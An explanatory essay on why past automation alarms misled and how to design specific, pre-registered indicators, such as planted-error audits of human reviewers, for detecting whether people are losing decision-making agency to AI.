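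President Johnson appointed a commission on automation in December 1964, and it reported in 1966. It accepted that productivity was growing faster than before the war, at about 3.2% a year instead of 2%, but outside farming growth had risen only to about 2.5%. The commission blamed persistent unemployment mainly on weak demand and concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2014) says this proved true for the 1960s, but that economists disagree about whether it will stay true.

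Productivity is still easy to misread. In *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, Luck finds that slower growth in labor input can account for all of the latest measured pickup in American multifactor productivity, the part of growth that economists usually credit to technology and efficiency.

### The 47% estimate

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. They and a group of machine learning researchers judged whether each of 70 occupations could be automated, and an algorithm extended those judgments to 702 occupations. They defined "high risk" as a probability of automation above 70% over an unspecified period, perhaps a decade or two.

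The estimate concerned what machines might be able to do, but many readers took it as a forecast that 47% of workers would lose their jobs. *Don't Fear the Robots* (2018) describes a narrative of imminent mass unemployment that was preoccupying policymakers and the media, and cites the 47% figure as an example of the reports behind it.

About 144 million Americans had jobs in 2013, and about 163 million do now. Unemployment is 4.1%, according to EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no alarms across four measures in November* (2026). In 2016, a study for the OECD by Melanie Arntz and colleagues examined the tasks within each job and put only 9% of American jobs at high risk, because most jobs include some tasks that are hard to automate.

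Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations has also matched later evidence poorly. They gave loan officers a 98% chance of automation and software developers about 4%, yet the clearest signs of reduced hiring since 2022 are in software development.

### Were these alarms wrong or just early?

Work's New Age (2014), a personal blog, defends the 1964 memorandum by arguing that its predictions could still come true. That is possible, but anyone can say the same of any failed forecast that gave no date. A stricter test is whether the statistic later moved in the predicted direction for the predicted reason.

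By that test, the alarm of the 1930s was wrong, because unemployment fell while machines improved. The 1964 alarm was wrong about its own decade and about productivity growth, which slowed instead of speeding up. Its broader claim, that machines would one day do most work with little human help, could still come true. Frey and Osborne's "decade or two" runs until 2033, so it is too soon to call their estimate wrong, though it was a poor guide to the first decade.

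All three alarms were about jobs and income. The 1964 debate came closest to agency when Theobald (1964), who had helped prepare the memorandum, wrote in *Cybernation and Human Rights* that a few people at computers could often control whole systems of machines. Even this describes power moving to a small group of humans, and nobody measured it. Leavitt and Whisler's 1958 forecast about managers was more directly about who decides, but the available test was a headcount.

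The record of false alarms should lower confidence in alarms based on unemployment, productivity or pay. It is much weaker evidence about alarms based on who makes decisions, because nobody has used data to raise one.

### Running the indicators backwards

Suppose someone had tracked ten indicators during these episodes, using the warning levels below. The figures are American, except those on discretion, which are British.

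| Indicator and warning level | 1930s | 1960s | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment above 10% | Fired | Quiet | Quiet |
| Productivity growth well above its earlier trend | Fired | Fired | Quiet |
| Mix of occupations changing faster than in 1990–2017 | Fired | Fired | Quiet |
| Labor share below 60% | No official series | Quiet | Fired |
| Managers' share of jobs down half a point in a decade | Quiet | Fired | Quiet |
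| Fewer workers moving into new job titles | No data | No data | Quiet |
| Falling discretion at work | No data | No data | Quiet |
| Human share of major decisions below half | No data | No data | No data |
| Reviewers miss most planted errors | No data | No data | No data |
| Staff can't take decisions back | No data | No data | No data |

Of the 16 readings with data, 7 (44%) fired. If people weren't losing agency to machines in any of these episodes, all seven were false alarms. But 44% is probably too high as a general rate, because the table covers only periods when people were already worried. The warning levels are also a choice, and anyone choosing them today knows how the episodes ended.

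The unemployment and productivity indicators both gave false alarms in the 1930s, but only the productivity indicator did in the 1960s. The labor share indicator gave no alarm in the 1960s but gave a false one in 2013, after a fall that began before modern AI. The only indicators that gave no false alarms had data for just one of the three episodes.

The indicators in the last three rows are the most relevant to agency but have no data. Nobody knows how often they would have given false alarms in the past, so their false alarm rates have to come from new tests.

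### If AI can also do the new work

Past alarms proved false largely because people moved into work that machines couldn't do. If AI can do the new work as well, the record of looms, mainframes and industrial robots may tell us little about its effects. Nordhaus gives a version of this argument that compares how fast machines take over tasks (displacement) with how fast new tasks for people appear (reinstatement). People have to do the work of automating tasks with ordinary machines, but superintelligent machines could do it themselves and take over tasks faster than new ones appear.

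In his cockpit example, going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, and a person still flies the plane. Going from one to none makes output per pilot infinite and removes the human contribution. A long record of crews shrinking from three to two to one wouldn't show what happens when the last pilot is removed.

The argument is logically sound, but Theobald made it too in 1964, when he wrote that cybernation was completely new and couldn't be treated as a continuation of the previous 150 years. He was wrong about the machines of his time, which couldn't read a letter or write a usable program without detailed human instructions. Current AI can do both, so the claim is much stronger now, but it still needs its own evidence.

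We could get that evidence by following tasks that didn't exist in 2022. Suppose employers create 100 new kinds of task over three years. If they give 80 of them to people, reinstatement is still working, but if they give 80 to AI from the start, the historical record is no longer much of a guide to what happens next. Even then, people could still be directing the work that AI does, so someone would have to check who sets the aims of the new tasks.

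### Forecasters who expected too little

Alarms about jobs have tended to overestimate change, but recent forecasts of AI capabilities have mostly been too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

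Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. It had reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer was that AI wouldn't solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI seemed to have solved one the month before, although formally validating the result could take several years.

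Some forecasts were accurate or too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The main miss was on a cybersecurity benchmark, where forecasters were 20 points too low. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their own unusually fast scenario, and later raised that figure to about 75%.

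Todd also notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Underestimating AI's abilities therefore doesn't prove that people are losing jobs or control faster than expected. It does mean that those abilities can arrive years before an agency planned to start measuring. An agency that in 2025 scheduled its first baseline tests for 2030, when it expected AI to become capable enough to matter, would already be too late.

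### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Economists have tried to define in advance how a radical change would appear in the statistics. Nordhaus defines an economic singularity as a point after which AI makes growth accelerate without limit, and in practice dates it to the year when growth passes 20%. In his model, this depends on how easily computers and software can replace labor. If they replace it easily, capital's share of income rises toward 100% and growth keeps accelerating. If they don't, labor remains a bottleneck, and even very cheap computing eventually stops speeding up growth.

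He derived six tests and applied them to American data up to about 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
|---|---|
| Capital replaces labor easily | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Negative |
| Computers, software and similar assets are a rising share of capital | Positive |
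| Official figures miss rapid productivity growth | Negative |

Nordhaus also estimated how far off the singularity would be, given the two positive tests. In his simulation, rapid growth becomes obvious once capital receives 80% of income. Capital's share was about 40% and rising by about half a percentage point a year, so it would reach 80% around 2100. A test can therefore be positive just because a figure is moving in the predicted direction, even if it is moving very slowly.

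Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates the exercise each month. It covers three of Nordhaus's six tests with five data series and adds seven series of its own. For each of the 12, the lab models how the series behaved up to 2019 and simulates the range of later values that would be normal if it had stayed near its 2010 level. A reading above 80% of the simulated values counts as mild evidence of transformation, and one above 95% counts as strong evidence. On July 1, 2026, two series showed strong evidence, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral. The lab concluded that there was "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

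If nothing unusual was happening, six or more of the 12 indicators would reach the mild level only about 2% of the time if they were independent, but they aren't. Three of them measure the growing importance of software or information equipment, so one investment boom could push up all three. The rule also compares each series with its 2010 level rather than its earlier trend, so a rise that began long ago can count as strong evidence just by continuing. The lab describes capital's share of income, one of the two strong indicators, as continuing its historical trend.

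These tests concern growth, and they would be a poor guide to agency even if they predicted growth perfectly. In Nordhaus's simulation, labor's share of income falls toward zero while wages rise very fast, because even a tiny share of an enormous economy is a large amount. This pattern resembles relative disempowerment, but the same figures would fit a society in which people owned the machines and gave them all their instructions.

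### The Sahm rule

The economist Claudia Sahm proposed a simpler fixed test in 2019. Her rule signals a recession when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its low of the previous 12 months. She meant it to trigger government payments automatically, without waiting for an official announcement.

*The Sahm Rule Trigger* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) reports that the Sahm rule had fired by the fourth month of each of the nine American recessions since 1960. Before 2024, it had given one clear false alarm, in November 1976. In July 2024 the indicator reached 0.53 and the rule fired again, but no recession followed. *This recession indicator is flashing red* (Daniel, 2024) reports that Sahm said on the day that she wasn't concerned about a recession at that moment.

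About a third of the previous year's rise in unemployment had come from people entering or returning to the labor force, and layoffs were still low. Someone who starts looking for work raises the unemployment rate just as someone who loses a job does. The rule uses only the unemployment rate, so it couldn't distinguish the two.

The rule also works less well outside the United States. The OECD's *Can we predict recessions using only unemployment data* (2026) tested it in 32 countries, with a separate threshold for each. Even so, 37% of the alerts were false, and the rule missed an average of 31% of recessions. *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026) found that, with the original American threshold, the rule caught only 4 of Japan's 11 recessions. In 1934 the Japanese indicator reached 3.98 points, almost eight times the threshold, without a recession.

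An indicator picked from a large set can have a perfect record and still fail on new data. Michaillat (2025), in *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests*, built 95,832 indicators from unemployment and job vacancies. In data up to 2021, 1,521 of them detected every American recession since 1929 without a false alarm. About a third of these, including the one the method had selected as best, then lost their perfect record in the slowdown of 2023–2024. None of the 4,356 indicators that used unemployment alone was perfect over the whole period.

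Michaillat had 15 recessions to learn from, but there is no confirmed case of a society losing its agency to machines, so we can't measure how often an indicator would detect such a loss. Any estimate has to come from an argument about how the loss would happen, or from smaller cases, such as a single government agency.

### What one signal is worth

Even rough estimates help show how far a signal should change someone's opinion. Suppose there is a 5% chance that people in some country are losing agency, and that a broad indicator, such as a falling labor share, appears 80% of the time if they are and 30% of the time if they aren't.

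Imagine 1,000 countries in that position. People are losing agency in 50 of them, and the indicator fires in 40 of those. It also fires in 285 of the 950 countries where people aren't losing agency. Of the 325 countries where it fires, only 40, or about 12%, have the problem. The indicator firing therefore raises the probability from 5% to about 12%, but it is still much more likely to be a false alarm.

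The general formula uses odds:

odds after the signals = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × …

LR, the likelihood ratio, is how many times as often an indicator fires when the feared change is real as when it is not. For the broad indicator it is 80/30, or about 2.7. A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying the ratios, as the formula does, is valid only if the indicators are independent, meaning that once you know whether agency is being lost, knowing whether one indicator fired doesn't help you predict the others.

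| What fires | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that agency is being lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing observed yet | | 5% |
| One broad indicator | 2.7 | 12% |
| Two independent broad indicators | 7.1 | 27% |
| Three independent broad indicators | 19 | 50% |
| Three broad indicators that mostly move together | 3.0 | 14% |
| One specific test | 20 | 51% |
| One specific test and one independent broad indicator | 53 | 74% |

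The specific test fires 60% of the time if agency is being lost and 3% of the time if it isn't. It misses more real cases than the broad indicator does, but it so rarely fires for other reasons that when it does fire, it is as strong evidence as three independent broad indicators firing together.

In the fifth row, the three indicators are assumed to move as one 80% of the time and independently the rest of the time. Together they then raise the probability to 14%, barely more than the 12% from one indicator alone. A recession, for example, could raise unemployment, cut the hiring of young people and lead companies to dismiss managers. Someone who counted these as three independent signals would put the probability at 50%.

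Something similar may have happened recently with recession indicators. Bloomberg Law's *US Recession Risk Is Receding as We Move Into 2026* (2025) notes that the yield curve signaled a recession in 2022, two years before the Sahm rule did. Both of these respected indicators were wrong in the same unusual period after the pandemic.

Statistical methods can't always correct for the overlap between indicators. Michaillat considered weighting his indicators to allow for it, but they were so similar that the weights were unstable, so he weighted them equally. Adding a signal from a different kind of source helps more than using a better formula to combine similar ones.

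Indicators that don't fire are also evidence. If two independent broad indicators fire and a third doesn't, the probability is about 10%, lower than after a single signal. People who collect only the alarming figures will miss this. But when a specific test doesn't fire, the probability falls only from 5% to about 2%, since the test would also miss 40% of real cases.

All of these results depend on the 5% starting point, so people who agree about what the test found can still disagree about whether to act. Someone who starts at 1% should reach 17% after the specific test fires, and someone who starts at 20% should reach 83%.

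### Setting the warning level

Someone who watches 20 unrelated indicators, each with a 5% chance of an unusual reading in any year, will find at least one unusual reading in 64% of years. If she picks her warning levels after looking at the data, she can nearly always find an alarm, or avoid one just as easily. Publishing the levels beforehand prevents both, provided that the rule also covers how to calculate the figure. *Has the Recession Started?* (2024) put the unemployment indicator for July 2024 at 0.49, just below Sahm's threshold, while the Congressional Research Service put it at 0.53, just above.

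Most of the effort should go into making tests specific, because a low false alarm rate adds more than a high detection rate. A planted-error test alone isn't specific enough, because it would flag a permit official who only applies a formula that legislators control. A better test would raise an alarm only if reviewers missed most planted errors in decisions that call for judgment, and nobody above them could change how the system decides. Requiring both conditions would miss some real cases but prevent many false alarms.

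Someone would still have to show that the false alarm rate is about 3%. If it were 10%, a signal would raise the probability to 24% instead of 51%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 3% would take 99 tests with no false alarms, all in organizations where people are clearly in control. A test run once a year with a 3% false alarm rate has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm in ten years, so two failures in a row should count for much more than one.

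Signals should also come from different kinds of data. Labor's and capital's shares of income, for example, amount to one signal, because one falls when the other rises. A planted-error test, a drill without AI and a survey of who can change a decision would share fewer causes, although a badly run agency might do poorly on all three for reasons unrelated to AI.

How high to set the level depends on what a mistake would cost. If *p* is the probability that agency is being lost, *F* the cost of responding to a false alarm and *L* the extra harm from responding late to a real one, it makes sense to respond when

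p > F / (F + L)

A cheap response therefore needs less evidence than an expensive one. With invented costs, a government might plan like this:

| Response | Cost of a late alarm compared with a false one | Respond above |
|---|---|---|
| Record how well staff work without AI | 49 times | 2% |
| Audit a sample of decisions | 9 times | 10% |
| Run a full drill with the system off | 3 times | 25% |
| Return the decisions to people | Equal | 50% |

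On these figures, one broad signal would justify an audit, and two independent ones would justify a drill. Returning the decisions to people would require a specific test or equally strong evidence. Recording how well staff work without AI is worth doing at 5%, before any indicator has fired.

A late alarm probably does more harm here than in a recession, since a government can still send out payments a few months late, but it can't quickly replace experts who have retired. That is a reason to set the first thresholds low, but not to choose whichever indicator would have given the earliest warnings in the past. When Michaillat compared ways of selecting recession indicators, choosing those with the earliest first warnings worked worst on new data. Employ America's *Even if Sahm Rules Might Not Be Right This Time* cautions that people usually design such rules to avoid false alarms, so some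 risk remains when a rule has not been triggered, and that the rules are better for responding to a recession than for preventing one.

### A question for forecasters

Forecasters can estimate whether a specific test will fire before anyone runs it, but only if the question leaves little room for argument. One version might be:

> Will an official auditor report by December 31, 2029 that human reviewers at a government agency caught fewer than 20% of the errors planted in an AI system's recommendations?

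The resolution terms would be:

- The auditor is a national audit office, a data protection authority or an agency's inspector general, in a country that belongs to the OECD.
- The decisions affect particular people or businesses, and the law leaves the official some discretion.
- The test includes at least 100 planted errors and at least 20 reviewers, who don't know which cases are tests.
- Two experts working without the system agreed beforehand that each planted recommendation was wrong.
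- A reviewer catches an error only if her response would have changed the final outcome.
- The question resolves Yes if any qualifying test finds a rate below 20%, and No if there is at least one qualifying test and none does.
- If no auditor publishes a qualifying test by the deadline, the question is void.

Reviewers who catch 30% of errors would score below 20% on a test with 100 planted errors only about 1% of the time, so bad luck is unlikely to produce a Yes. If many agencies ran the test, at least one result skewed by chance would be more likely, and the forecaster should allow for that. A Yes would show that approval was nominal at one agency. A separate check would be needed to find out whether anyone higher up still controlled the decisions.

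The last term matters because auditors might never run such a test. Without the term, a No could mean either that reviewers did well or that nobody looked. The term also makes the question conditional on somebody running the test. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges.
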